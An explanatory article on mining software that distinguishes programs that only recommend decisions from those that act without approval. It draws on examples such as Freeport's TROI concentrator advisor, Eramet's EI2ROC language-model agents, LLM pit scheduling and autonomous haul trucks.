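# Mining software that takes decisions and mining software that only recommends them

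## What does it mean for mine software to recommend a decision or to take it?

Mines use software at almost every stage of their work, from designing the pit to dosing chemicals in the processing plant. Decision-support software presents a forecast, a warning or a recommendation and changes nothing until a person acts. An autonomous decision-making system selects an action and carries it out without a person approving that action. For example, a program that tells the person directing the trucks which shovel a truck should go to is decision support, while one that sends a driverless truck to that shovel is autonomous. Both may use the same data and calculations, and they can easily look alike on screen.

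### How a mine works

Most open-pit mines repeat one cycle. A drill rig bores a pattern of holes into the rock, a crew fills the holes with explosive and fires it, and a shovel or loader lifts the broken rock into haul trucks. The trucks carry ore to a crusher and waste rock to a dump. In the processing plant, mills grind the crushed ore and other equipment separates the valuable mineral from the rest, often using chemicals. Underground mines do much the same in tighter spaces, although some rely on gravity instead of most of the blasting. In block caving, miners cut away the base of an ore body so that it collapses under its own weight, and loaders collect the broken ore at drawpoints, the openings beneath it.

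The decisions in this cycle are made on very different timescales. A driver, or the software replacing the driver, has about a second to decide whether to brake. Dispatch, the choice of which truck goes to which loading machine and which dumping point, happens every few minutes, whenever a truck tips its load. Plant operators change setpoints, the target values that a controller holds (such as a feed rate or a chemical dose), over minutes or hours. A shift boss decides once or twice a day where crews will work and which machines go to the workshop. Engineers plan the shape of the pit and the order of extraction over years.

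Software tends to act alone on fast decisions and to advise on slow ones, because a person cannot approve the fastest decisions in time. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres in three seconds, which is roughly the time a person needs to read a question and press a button, so nobody can approve each use of the brakes. A ten-year mine plan can wait for a board meeting. The choice is harder for dispatch and plant setpoints, where a person could approve every action but the mining company may not want to wait or to pay for it.

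Haul trucks are the most common autonomous machines in mining. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu announced its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class in April 2026, according to the *Canadian Mining Journal*. The Chinese supplier CiDi claims to have shipped more than 1,900 trucks, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*. Eacon, which fits driving systems to other makers' trucks, claims more than 3,100 in UA.News' *SANY deploys 60 autonomous electric dump trucks at Tibet mine*. Together, these claims total about 6,000, but Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, gives a worldwide count of 3,832 for July 2025 and a forecast of close to 5,000 by 2030. Growth explains part of the gap, and the rest may be because some shipped trucks are not in use.

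### What happens if nobody responds?

Mine software takes a decision if its output is carried out even when nobody responds; otherwise it only recommends one. Suppose the software produces an output at two in the morning, while the person who should see it is dealing with a breakdown. If a truck moves or a valve opens anyway, the software has taken the decision, regardless of how the vendor describes the product. If the output stays on the screen until it is out of date, the software has only made a recommendation.

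The word "automation" does not distinguish software that recommends a decision from software that takes it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, applies the word to any device or system that independently performs a function people used to perform. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same definition, and its examples range from mine-planning software to driverless haul trucks, which behave very differently when the person at the desk leaves. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) comes closer by defining an autonomous system as one that forms several courses of action and selects one to pursue. To take a decision, software must also carry out its selection, because a program that only recommends a shovel has compared options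 and selected one too.

Four arrangements cover most of the ground between a bare suggestion and a machine that answers to nobody.

- Suggestion. The software displays one or more options, and a person who likes one carries it to the equipment by radio or by hand. Engineers call this an open loop.
- Action after approval. The software prepares an instruction and sends it to the equipment once a person agrees.
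- Action unless vetoed. The software announces an action, waits for a set time, and goes ahead if nobody cancels.
- Action without notice. The software acts first. People may learn of it afterwards, or never.

If nobody responds, a suggestion or an action that needs approval is not carried out, but an action subject only to veto goes ahead, as does one taken without notice. The line between decision support and autonomy therefore falls between approval and veto. Approval fits a little awkwardly with the engineers' term "closed loop", which means that the software sends its output directly to the equipment. Software that needs approval also does this, but only after a person approves the action. It still counts as decision support because nothing moves until that person acts.

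The test needs care when a person has little time to respond or when the advice goes to another program. A five-second veto, offered to someone watching nine machines, is hardly different from no notice at all. Amit Pandey, co-founder of Augmen.io, writes in the Hindustan Times that the biggest gains will come when the mine plan communicates with the fleet and the plant adjusts to the ore arriving from the mine. If a planning program recommends a digging sequence and the fleet software adopts it automatically, there is no person between them who could fail to respond, so the recommendation is effectively an action.

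The test also does not show which arrangement is safer, because the consequences of not acting on a recommendation vary. They range from a truck standing idle for a minute, in the case of a dispatch suggestion, to a possible collision, in the case of a collision warning.

### Two shovels and a closed road

Suppose a truck has just tipped its load and needs a new assignment. Shovel A is 6 minutes away and has a 5-minute queue. Shovel B is 9 minutes away and has no queue. The truck would start loading after 6 + 5 = 11 minutes at A and after 9 minutes at B. The software picks B, which saves 2 minutes.

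If the software only makes a suggestion, the dispatcher sees "B" on a screen and radios the driver, and the truck waits if the dispatcher is busy. If the software needs approval, it sends the assignment to the truck when the dispatcher clicks once, and the truck waits until then. If the dispatcher has a veto, the assignment appears with a countdown of, say, 20 seconds, after which the truck leaves for B unless the dispatcher cancels. If the software acts without notice, the truck leaves at once and the dispatcher sees its marker move on the map.

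On an ordinary day, the argument for letting the software act is strong. If a fleet makes 300 trips in a shift and the software saves 2 minutes on each, the mine gains ten hours of truck time. If a dispatcher takes 30 seconds to approve each assignment, the mine loses a quarter of that gain, and the dispatcher probably approves nearly all of them anyway.

Now suppose the road to B closed ten minutes ago after a bank slumped onto it, and the software's map does not show the closure. The software's answer is wrong, even though its arithmetic is still correct.

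A dispatcher who heard about the slump on the radio will ignore the suggestion and send the truck to A, losing a few seconds. A dispatcher who has not heard will follow the mistaken suggestion. Having a person review the suggestion helps only if that person has the missing fact and uses it. Under approval, the dispatcher has the same fact and can still refuse, but accepting now takes one click, while refusing means working out an alternative. By the two-hundredth assignment of the shift, the dispatcher may accept with little thought. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong.

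If the dispatcher has a veto, they must know of the closure and look at the right screen within 20 seconds to use it. If the software acts without notice, the first safeguard is the truck itself, which may stop if the closure includes something its sensors can detect, such as a heap of earth across the road. If the heap is 5 minutes away, the truck takes 5 minutes to get there and 5 to come back, then needs another 11 at A. Loading therefore starts after 21 minutes, although the decision was meant to save 2.

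The error also repeats. No truck reaches B, so the queue there stays at zero and B still looks quicker. With a rule this simple, the software keeps sending each truck that comes free at the same dump to B until the queue at A falls below 3 minutes, which brings A's total under 9. A human dispatcher could make the same mistake, but would probably hear from the first driver and not repeat it.

### The ten-level scale

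The best-known scale for arrangements like these comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). This Massachusetts Institute of Technology report reviews how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with particular attention to supervisory control. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, watches, and intervenes only when necessary instead of approving each action. An operator on a ship can hardly steer every movement of an arm on the seabed over a slow link, so someone has to decide how much the computer does between instructions.

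Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation. Later writers mostly use the shorter wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording and shows the four arrangements beside it.

| Level | What the software does | Arrangement | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a person decides and acts alone | None | Nothing happens |
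| 2 | Lists all the options | Suggestion | The advice lapses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Suggestion | The advice lapses |
| 4 | Puts forward one option | Suggestion | The advice lapses |
| 5 | Carries out that option if a person approves | Action after approval | The advice lapses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action unless vetoed | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Action without notice | The action goes ahead |
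| 8 | Acts, and reports if a person asks | Action without notice | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own logic calls for a report | Action without notice | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts and takes no account of people | Action without notice | The action goes ahead |

Only the step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options reach the person. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what people are told afterwards, which matters a good deal when investigating a mistake but comes too late to stop the truck. The numbers only rank the arrangements. The gap between 5 and 6 is far more important than the gap between 3 and 4, so an average level for a whole mine would mean very little.

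### Four stages of a single decision

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, so they divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which a single number for the whole task doesn't show.

In the shovel example, satellite positioning and the road map supply the information. Forecasting driving and queueing times is the analysis, picking B is the decision, and sending the truck is the action. The error about the closed road is in the information, and the later stages worked as designed.

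This is why an approval button can fail to catch the fault, which entered two stages before the button, at a point earlier than the decision itself. If everything the dispatcher sees comes from the same map, the dispatcher is approving a choice using the same faulty information that produced it. Approval is most useful when the person has another source, such as a radio, a window, or a colleague who drove past. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that automation tends to remove these sources. A person who moves from the machine to a control room loses sights, sounds, smells and vibration that used to give early notice of trouble.

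The stages also distinguish two kinds of partial automation that a single scale lumps together. A maintenance program may gather sensor readings and forecast a pump failure with no human involvement, then leave the decision and the repair to the workshop. An autonomous drill rig can bore holes alone after an engineer decides where they go. The two systems need almost entirely different supervision.

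### Why one mine sits at several levels

Northparkes, a block-caving copper and gold mine in New South Wales, is an example of a mixed operation. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues visited the mine and interviewed its operators, safety staff and project manager. Typically, three operators in a control room on the surface each run three underground loaders.

Work on one load of ore passes between the operator and the software several times. The operator fills the bucket by remote control, with joysticks and pedals that copy those in the cab. The operator then switches the loader to automated mode, and it drives to the bin, dumps the ore and returns to a drawpoint the operator has selected, all without further help. If a stretch of roadway has deteriorated, the operator can mark it on the screen and set a lower maximum speed there. Selecting the drawpoint is human work, close to level 1. The driving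 is around level 7, within operating limits (the actions, places and value ranges in which software may act without approval) that the operator can tighten.

Software also plays a part when an operator fills the bucket manually. Loaders under manual control kept hitting the drawpoint walls. They already carried laser scanners for autonomous driving, so the system's designers used the scanners to change the colours on the operator's display as the loader approached a wall. The same signal applied the brakes before the loader hit the wall, even if the operator overlooked the colours.

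The shift boss's job has a different level of automation again, so asking how autonomous Northparkes is makes sense only for a particular task. When Burgess-Limerick and colleagues wrote, work had begun on software to calculate the best extraction pattern in real time. It was meant to advise the shift boss, who has much longer to decide than the second or less allowed for braking, which a system does by itself.

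Levels can also vary by place. According to the Hindustan Times article, BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile has 33 autonomous trucks and 11 autonomous drills in one pit, Escondida Norte. That pit accounts for about 30% of the mine's production.

Northparkes also suggests that a step up in automation doesn't always reduce people's control, although the ten levels encourage that assumption. The operators there could reroute loaders and slow them on particular stretches of road, and their running wish list led to many changes in the system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue for giving operators as much control over the automation as possible, but note that design engineers naturally tend to restrict operators.

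### Autonomy and remote control

Reports about mining often discuss remote control and autonomy together. Both leave the cab empty, but they differ in who decides. Sheridan (1989) describes teleoperation, the technical name for remote control, as extending a person's sensing and handling through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators, and lists mining among its uses. The operator still chooses each movement. At Northparkes, for example, the bucket stops filling if the operator lets go of the joystick.

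An operator's distance from a machine is therefore a poor guide to whether software takes the decisions. Hindustan Zinc, an Indian producer, reports running a raise borer, a machine that drills shafts between levels of a mine, by remote control at its Sindesar Khurd mine. Nobody is beside the machine, but a person decides what it does. Rio Tinto can manage its iron-ore operations in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, and about 90% of its haul trucks there are autonomous. People in Perth set the trucks' work and watch it, but do not steer them.

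A person in the cab is also weak evidence that the software only recommends. Developers often test driverless trucks with a safety driver on board who intervenes only if something goes wrong. In July 2026, EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) announced that six converted trucks at a gold mine were running without safety drivers. Removing the safety drivers took away a safeguard, but the software was already driving the trucks.

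### Fixed rules and learned models

Autonomous equipment in mines does not always need artificial intelligence, though many writers treat it as a branch of AI and the National Academies make AI part of what it takes to develop an autonomous system. In the shovel example, a programmer can write the rule "add the driving time to the queueing time and take the smaller total" in one line, and anyone can check it. The rule involves no learning, yet it can send a 300-tonne truck down a closed road without a person's approval. The 5-minute queue forecast might well come from a learned model, which is software whose internal values a computer has fitted to past data, such as several months of truck movements. A single system can therefore use a learned model to predict and a fixed rule to decide.

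Whether software learned its behaviour and whether it acts alone are separate questions, and all combinations are possible. A pressure alarm and automatic braking near a wall can both run on fixed thresholds, but the alarm only warns, while the braking system acts. A model that forecasts equipment failure has learned from data and usually only advises. Hindustan Zinc reports a machine-learning system for autonomous chemical dosing, which by that description both learns and acts, and the company credits it with a cut of around 4% in its chemical-consumption norms.

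Software that follows a fixed rule fails when its author left out something that matters, and an engineer can usually find the missing condition and add it. A learned model can fail when conditions drift away from the data it was trained on, for instance in the first wet season after a dry one. Its engineers may have no single line of code to correct, and may need new data to train and test the model again.

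Suppliers seldom make clear whether their software recommends decisions or takes them. UA.News reports that the system on 60 driverless trucks at a copper mine in Tibet combines vehicle and ground sensors, adaptive control and machine learning, but does not specify whether machine learning is used to recognise obstacles, steer or assign the trucks. The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* reports that Komatsu and the software developer TIER IV aim to develop trucks that can load, haul and dump on live sites instead of only following fixed haul routes, but the partners have published no test data. Tata Steel reports more than 558 AI models across its business, in uses from process control to spotting boulders at its mines, but does not break down that total to show how many of them change anything before a person has agreed.

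## How does recommending software work, and what becomes of its advice?

At Bagdad, a copper mine in Arizona, software only recommends settings for the processing plant, known as a concentrator. A metallurgist decides whether to use each suggestion, and an operator then changes the controls. The mine's owner, the American producer Freeport-McMoRan, developed the software in 2018. McKinsey's *Inside a mining company’s AI transformation* describes the project in detail, but the consultancy helped build the software and has an interest in its success.

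### From sensor readings to a setpoint

Ore reaches the Bagdad concentrator with about 0.4% copper and leaves as a fine powder containing about 25%. Mills grind the rock, then the copper minerals attach to bubbles and float off in tanks called flotation cells. Recovery is the percentage of the ore's copper that ends up in the powder. Staff can influence it through 42 control settings, such as the mix of ore sizes going into the mill and the pH of the flotation cells.

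For years they kept all 42 settings within a single set of upper and lower limits, because they believed all the ore was one type. In 2018 the project team ran the mill's sensor data through a model and found seven types, based on how the ore behaved in the mill. Ore with more iron pyrite, for example, yielded more copper at a higher pH than the standard limits allowed.

When high-pyrite ore starts to arrive, the software, called TROI, first matches the sensor readings to one of the seven ore types. A model then predicts how much ore the mill will process and how much copper it will recover at any settings. The model is made up of thousands of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the readings) fitted to three years of operating data. Finally, a search program called a genetic algorithm tries many combinations of settings, keeps those with the highest predicted copper output,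 mixes and alters them, and tries the new combinations.

In an invented example, the current pH might be 10.5 with a predicted recovery of 86%, while the best combination has a pH of 11 and a predicted recovery of 87%. At 85,000 tons of ore a day, the mill grinds 42,500 tons in a 12-hour shift, containing about 170 tons of copper. Recovering one more percentage point of that copper would yield another 1.7 tons, worth about $9,000 at the mid-2018 price of $2.75 a pound.

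The metallurgist might accept the higher pH and pass it to the shift supervisor and operators, who change the setpoint. Or the metallurgist might know that a pH probe has been giving odd readings, reject the suggestion, and type a note explaining why. The developers read these notes every day. In both cases the sensors record how the mill performs next, and the team uses the results to improve the model.

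The Batu Hijau copper and gold mine in Indonesia has a similar arrangement. According to Okezone's *Teknologi Menjaga Batu Hijau* (2026), its owner, AMMAN, uses software called Artificial Intelligence Dashboard Automation to suggest chemical doses and water flows. People make every decision, and plant staff review the suggestions every four hours before applying any.

The prediction is the step most likely to mislead. McKinsey reports that the Bagdad team raised the model's accuracy to 96%, but does not define accuracy or describe the data used to test it. A model can predict normal running very well and still lead to poor advice, because the most interesting advice concerns settings that nobody has tried. Bagdad's technicians had strictly followed the mill's operating rules, so three years of data contained little about how the mill behaves outside them.

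### Good advice that people resist

TROI's most valuable recommendation, to feed the mill more ore per minute, was unwelcome. Staff had long kept a minimum stockpile of ore in front of the mill, and a faster feed would shrink the stockpile. The model did not include this minimum, and nobody knew whether it helped the mill run better.

For weeks the team followed less disruptive suggestions, many of which brought little or no gain. By mid-October 2018 production had risen by nowhere near the 10% that the analysis had predicted, and the site's general manager, Justin Cross, decided to try the faster feed. His superiors had already accepted that the experiment might make results worse for some months. Cross told the mine operators that he would not blame them for extra costs or breakdowns, but he allowed no experiments with worker safety or equipment integrity. The mine used more explosives,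 broke a long-standing rule by queuing trucks at the crusher, and kept the crusher full. On 19 October a technician sped up the conveyors. Copper production rose by 5% right away, and the mill kept running steadily even when the stockpile fell below its usual minimum.

Resisting this advice had cost the mine money, but the objection was reasonable. The faster feed worked partly because people also sped up mining and crushing so the stockpile wouldn't run out. An operator who followed the recommendation without those changes might have emptied it.

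In the last quarter of 2018, the mill processed over 85,000 tons of ore a day, 10% more than in the previous quarter, and recovery rose by one percentage point. The extra ore mattered much more than the extra recovery, since it came to roughly 7,700 tons a day containing about 31 tons of copper, while one point of recovery on 85,000 tons is only 3.4 tons of copper. It is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from the software, because the mine changed its blasting, truck queues and crushing at the same time, and McKinsey compares the quarter with the one before, not with a similar mill that lacked the software.

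### Bad advice that people accept

Automation bias causes the opposite failure, in which people accept bad advice. At first, Bagdad guarded against this by having metallurgists from Freeport and McKinsey question the recommendations at every shift. They found flaws in the software's logic and faulty sensor data. That much scrutiny takes a lot of staff time and is hard to sustain once most of the advice is sound. It also gets harder as advice comes more often. TROI went from making a recommendation every 12 hours to making one every three. If each recommendation covered all 42 settings, there could be 336 values to check in a day.

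McKinsey reports that by early December 2018, metallurgists were accepting more than 80% of TROI's recommendations. McKinsey helped to build the software, and it gives no count of recommendations and no study design. The acceptance rate also can't show whether the decisions were good. Suppose two plants each receive 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad. At the first plant, staff accept all the good ones and refuse all the bad ones. At the second, staff accept 80 without really looking, and happen to take 64 good ones and 16 bad ones. Both plants accept 80%, but staff at the second have made 32 mistakes by refusing 16 good recommendations and accepting 16 bad ones.

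To measure automation bias, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. They could, for example, plant wrong recommendations in a simulated control room and count how many the operators accept. The Bagdad figure measures only agreement, which may have risen because the advice improved, the metallurgists checked it less, or both.

Refusals are also hard to score because the mill never runs at the settings a metallurgist turns down, so nobody finds out whether the advice was right. Bagdad's metallurgists partly got around this by occasionally applying settings that looked questionable to see whether they would work. This was a good way to learn, but it means they doubted some of the recommendations they accepted.

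The staff also started to compete with the software, watching which type of ore was coming in, guessing what TROI would recommend, and making the change first. Five years later, Cory Stevens, by then president of Freeport's mining services division, was still describing this habit to Kuykendall and Keen (2023) in *Power of AI*. It makes the acceptance rate even harder to interpret, since a recommendation that matches what the operator has already done needs no decision. But it's probably a useful defence against automation bias, because a person who has worked out an answer beforehand is more likely to notice when the software's is odd.

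### How far the advice has spread

*Freeport-McMoRan turns data into value* (Buckley, Robinson and Sellschop, McKinsey Quarterly, 2023) describes how Freeport then adapted TROI for its other mines in the Americas. Each site could reuse about 60% of the core code and had to customise the rest. Freeport put metallurgists and plant operators on the development team at every site, where they asked why the software had made each recommendation and whether it made sense. The company hoped to process another 125,000 metric tons a day across its mines, enough to produce about 200 million more pounds of copper a year, without building a new concentrator. Buckley and colleagues report that Freeport had achieved most of this vision by 2023, but they give no total for the gains.

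Accounts of the savings differ slightly. In McKinsey's original case study, the gains at Bagdad let Freeport avoid most of a $200 million expansion, while in the 2023 article they let the company halve its planned spending. On an undated client page, McKinsey attributes a 5–10% increase in production to hourly changes of settings. Stevens told Kuykendall and Keen that the gains were 10–15% in throughput and a couple of percentage points in recovery.

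In October 2023, seven of Freeport's ten concentrators had such models, according to Kuykendall and Keen. It is less clear how widely the company uses them now. Freeport-McMoRan's *America at 250* (2026), published in June, covers a new remote operations centre in Phoenix, better ore sensors and software that monitors trucks, but doesn't mention the concentrator models. In *Freeport Announces Plans to Boost U.S. Copper & Molybdenum Production*, the company said it had approved a $4.5 billion expansion of Bagdad that should more than double the mine's milling rate. Better settings raised throughput by about a tenth in 2018, which is too little to replace an expansion of that size.

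Of the 19 major miners that McKinsey tracks, 15 reported financial gains from AI in the third quarter of 2026, up from four in the previous quarter, according to the Canadian Mining Journal. Ten of the 19 reported gains in their processing plants.

This tally is weak evidence. It stopped on 11 September, before the quarter ended, and McKinsey did not name the companies or disclose how much money each had gained. McKinsey calls the figures "realized value claims", and Ferran Pujol, the partner who presented them, called them a first data point that still needs confirmation. Companies have yet to separate the gains from changes in metal prices and ordinary operating improvements. McKinsey also sells this kind of work to miners. Because the tally covers AI in general, it does not show how much of the gain came from software that only recommends.

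McKinsey rated individual uses and reserved its highest rating for those with tools in production and a financial figure in a company's results or a regulatory filing. Adjusting mill and flotation settings, the task TROI was built for, was the only processing use to reach that level. Optimising water and chemical use, which AMMAN's software attempts, was still "emerging", meaning companies had deployed a tool or quantified its effect, but not both.

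Opinions differ on how long people should keep the final say over plant settings. Pujol said that the most advanced companies are connecting models directly to plant controls, which would let the models apply their own advice. At the same event Akilan Kapilan, a director at Microsoft, argued that models should recommend options and leave control with metallurgists and other specialists, because models can give wrong answers when they lack reliable data.

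### EI2ROC, a language model in the control room

TROI handles one kind of question about one kind of plant. Developers are now trying AI agents on a wider range of questions. These systems, usually built on a language model, plan steps and use other software to carry them out. Eramet, a French mining group, has a prototype called EI2ROC for the control rooms where dispatchers monitor and direct a mine. In *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026), Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla describe its design and a small trial at a working Eramet site. Two of the three work for Eramet.

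A dispatcher can type a question such as "Why did performance drop last week?" A language model called the orchestrator breaks the question into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each with its own model, tools and copies of company procedures. One agent calculates how effectively the equipment was used and looks up reasons for downtime. Another examines the haulage cycle, including queues, payloads and trip times. A third, meant to forecast how much the fleet can haul, was not connected during the trial. In a layer below the agents, other programs clean and label the production records and rainfall data.

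The language models choose which calculations to run, and ordinary programs carry them out. The orchestrator then writes an answer and attaches a record of the steps behind it. In an example Guerin and colleagues invented to show the format, the answer attributes a 7.3% fall in shovel effectiveness to an unplanned mechanical stoppage and suggests an investigation. The record would help a dispatcher check the reasoning, but it can't reveal a fact missing from the data, like the closed road in the earlier shovel example.

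EI2ROC has three autonomy settings, which the mine can choose separately for each agent and type of situation. The suggestion and approval settings both leave the decision to the dispatcher. The automatic setting lets the agent act alone, within a fixed list of reversible actions that the mine has authorised in advance. A mine could therefore switch an agent from recommending actions to taking them by changing a setting.

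That makes the safeguards important. The prototype checks the format of each request, whether the agent has permission to make it, and how many requests the agent sends. It also keeps a log that nobody can rewrite. But Guerin and colleagues state that it does not yet enforce the design's health and safety rules at run time, which is an essential safeguard. Safety therefore depends on the autonomy settings alone, and if someone puts a dangerous action on the automatic list by mistake, no separate safety rule will block it.

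The trial ran from 7 April to 30 June 2026 with a small number of dispatchers, and there was activity on 31 days. The language models cost $19.63 in total, which implies about 40 to 70 questions. Guerin and colleagues report four of them in detail.

| Question | Time to answer (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly performance review | 70 | $0.33 |
| Monthly performance review | 100 | $0.42 |
| Five-week trend analysis | 130 | $0.39 |
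| Diagnosis of one machine | 80 | $0.28 |
| Median | 90 | $0.36 |

An answer in 90 seconds is fast enough for reviewing last week's production but far too slow for a decision about braking. Guerin and colleagues leave millisecond-scale control to conventional systems. None of the four questions required the software to change anything at the mine, so these figures don't measure how well it would act under the approval or automatic settings.

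Guerin and colleagues don't show whether the answers were correct either. They ran no controlled evaluation and had no baseline, no set of known right answers and no human judges. They plan to compare the agents with human dispatchers later.

For the approval setting, Guerin and colleagues propose that the software should complete at least 90% of tasks successfully, with more critical tasks counting for more, and follow a correct sequence of steps at least 85% of the time. Below 85%, they argue, a dispatcher would have to redo the reasoning to check it, and approval would no longer save time. The concern is sensible, but there is little evidence for the numbers. For the 85% argument, they cite their own earlier paper on forecasting haulage capacity. They also describe the thresholds as consistent with SIL 2, a functional-safety grade that allows a dangerous failure in between one in 1,000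 and one in 100 demands, but a 90% success rate allows one failure in ten. Not every failure would be dangerous, but a dispatcher would still have to catch a lot of bad advice. They do call the thresholds starting points, which a panel of dispatchers and superintendents should revise.

### Sim2Schedule, a language model that plans a pit

A language model can also be given a slower decision, the order in which to dig up an ore body. Planners divide the ground into blocks and try to maximise net present value, the sum of all future cash flows with later ones counting for less. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 a year from now counts as $90.91. This is difficult because good ore often lies under waste, which the mine must pay to remove first.

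Masum, Alves de Oliveira and Emu (2026), in *Sim2Schedule*, had language models make these choices in a simulated mine. At each step, a rule-based simulator lists the physically possible actions and the immediate gain or loss from each. A block is listed only when the blocks above it are gone. The language model picks one action, and the simulator updates the mine. In one example, digging out a 50-ton block costs $455 in discounted terms, and processing the 37 tons of ore inside it then brings in about $3,364. Language models tend to avoid actions that lose money at first, so the instructions and the simulator's minimum digging rates push them to dig anyway.

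Masum and colleagues used two openly available language models without extra training. They compared the results with a mathematical solver that searches for the best complete schedule, a "greedy" rule that always takes the largest immediate gain, and random choices. The table shows the results for a mine of 27 blocks over ten periods, using the better of the two models.

| Method | Net present value | Share of the solver's value |
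|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solver | $20,579 | 100% |
| Language model with current mine data | $19,456 | 94.5% |
| Language model without current mine data | $19,062 | 92.6% |
| Greedy rule | $19,062 | 92.6% |
| Random choices | $13,388 | 65.1% |

Masum and colleagues report that the language models reached 94–99% of the solver's value across all their tests, but the greedy rule, which takes only a line or two of code, already reached 92.6% in this case. With current mine data, the language model closed only about a quarter of the remaining gap to the solver, and without the data it did no better than the rule.

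For mines of more than 20 blocks, the solver's value is also only an approximate benchmark. Masum and colleagues let the solver stop once its schedule was provably within about 5% of the best possible value, so a language model that reaches 99% of the solver's value could still be several percent below the optimum.

The case for the language model rests more on speed, but the speed results are mixed. For 45 blocks, the better model took 31 minutes while the solver took three and a half hours, and the model's schedule was worth 1.2% less. In a separate test with 27 blocks, that model took about three times as long as the solver.

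As designed, Masum and colleagues' system is decision support, although they call the language model an autonomous decision-making agent. It gives the finished schedules to a person to compare, and nothing is mined unless someone acts on them. The plan's safety depends mostly on the simulator, which offers the model only feasible actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a language model would keep within slope limits by itself, and an error in the simulator's rules would carry over into the schedule.

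The simulated mines were tiny. Forty-five blocks of 50 tons make 2,250 tons, which the Bagdad mill would grind in under 40 minutes. The language models also worked with exact ore grades and fixed prices, whereas a real planner has only estimates of both. Masum and colleagues leave real ore bodies, uncertain grades and changing prices to future work.

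## How do driverless trucks and drills act without approval of each move?

An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless trucks and the site map, radio network and control software that direct them. People still draw the roads on the map, set speed limits, and usually choose where each truck stands while a shovel loads it, but they no longer approve the trucks' individual movements. The international standard ISO 17757 allows this division of decisions. Its definition of autonomous mode, which NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* reproduces, requires a machine to perform all its safety-critical functions without an operator, although an operator may still supply the destination.

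Central software manages the fleet, while software on each truck does the driving. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) describes a system in which a program called Dispatch assigns trucks to loading and dumping points, and another called FrontRunner guides them there. The table shows who or what decides at each step of a haul cycle. In it, a fixed rule is a simple "if this, then that", and a conventional algorithm is a longer calculation that engineers wrote out in full. Suppliers publish few details, so the last column is partly an inference from how engineers describe similar systems.

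| Step | Who or what decides | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving an assignment | Central software | Conventional algorithm |
| Reserving a stretch of road | Central software | Fixed rule |
| Following the path | Onboard software | Conventional algorithm |
| Locating the truck | Onboard software | Conventional algorithm |
| Detecting obstacles | Onboard software | Fixed thresholds, learned models or both |
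| Positioning at the loading machine | The loader's operator, then software | Human choice, then conventional algorithm |
| Dumping | Central software, then onboard software | Fixed sequence at an assigned place |
| Losing the signal | Onboard software | Fixed rule |

### From the assignment to the open road

After a driverless truck tips its load, the central software assigns it to a shovel. The truck then needs permission to set off, because another truck may need the same stretch of road. *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization*, by Hamada and Saito of Hitachi Construction Machinery, describes a solution the company borrowed from the railways. The central software divides each route into sections and lets only one driverless truck at a time onto each. As a truck nears the end of its section, it sends a request for the next one. If truck A already has permission for the place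 where two roads merge, truck B has to wait.

This rule also reduces radio traffic, since the central software does not need constant updates of every truck's position. Hamada and Saito estimate by calculation that a network could support about 1.7 times as many vehicles this way, so one with room for 60 vehicles under constant tracking could handle about 100. Their prototype trials, at a coal mine in eastern Australia, used three real trucks and some simulated ones.

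Once the truck has permission, it follows a line on a map stored on board. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the software steers it right and straightens it as the gap closes. Calculating the steering is harder for a dump truck than for a car, according to *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026), which describes work on a large driverless truck for construction sites. A full load changes the truck's mass and centre of gravity, wheels slip on steep ground, and hydraulic controls respond late.

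To follow the line, the software must also know where the truck is. It combines satellite positioning with an inertial unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Satellite positioning generally works well under the open sky, according to Otsuki and colleagues. A driverless taxi in a city can also check its position against buildings on a detailed map, but a pit has few distinctive features and its walls move as the mine digs, so a map gives the truck only a weak check on its position. If the satellite reading is two metres out, the truck can run two metres off its line while the software registers it as on course.

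### Obstacles and dust

The truck detects obstacles mainly with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes a lidar unit with 64 lasers that rotates ten times a second. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves just over a metre during each rotation, so the scanner causes little delay, but it is harder to tell which reflections come from solid objects.

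In the system Otsuki and colleagues describe, the software first separates the ground from everything standing on it. The standard method in Autoware, the open-source driving software they adapted, applies fixed limits for slope and height. On rough ground, one set of limits classified bumps as obstacles, while another classified small rocks as part of the ground. A newer method did better in a field comparison and distinguished a mannequin, a vehicle and plants from uneven terrain.

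Dust is the next problem, because a laser pulse can produce several echoes and in thick dust the strongest often comes from the dust itself. Otsuki and colleagues therefore set the lidar to report the farthest echo, which is more likely to come from a surface behind the dust. They also mark very weak echoes and discard them after the software has found the ground. The threshold for a weak echo is fixed, but they set it separately for each lidar because different models measure brightness on different scales.

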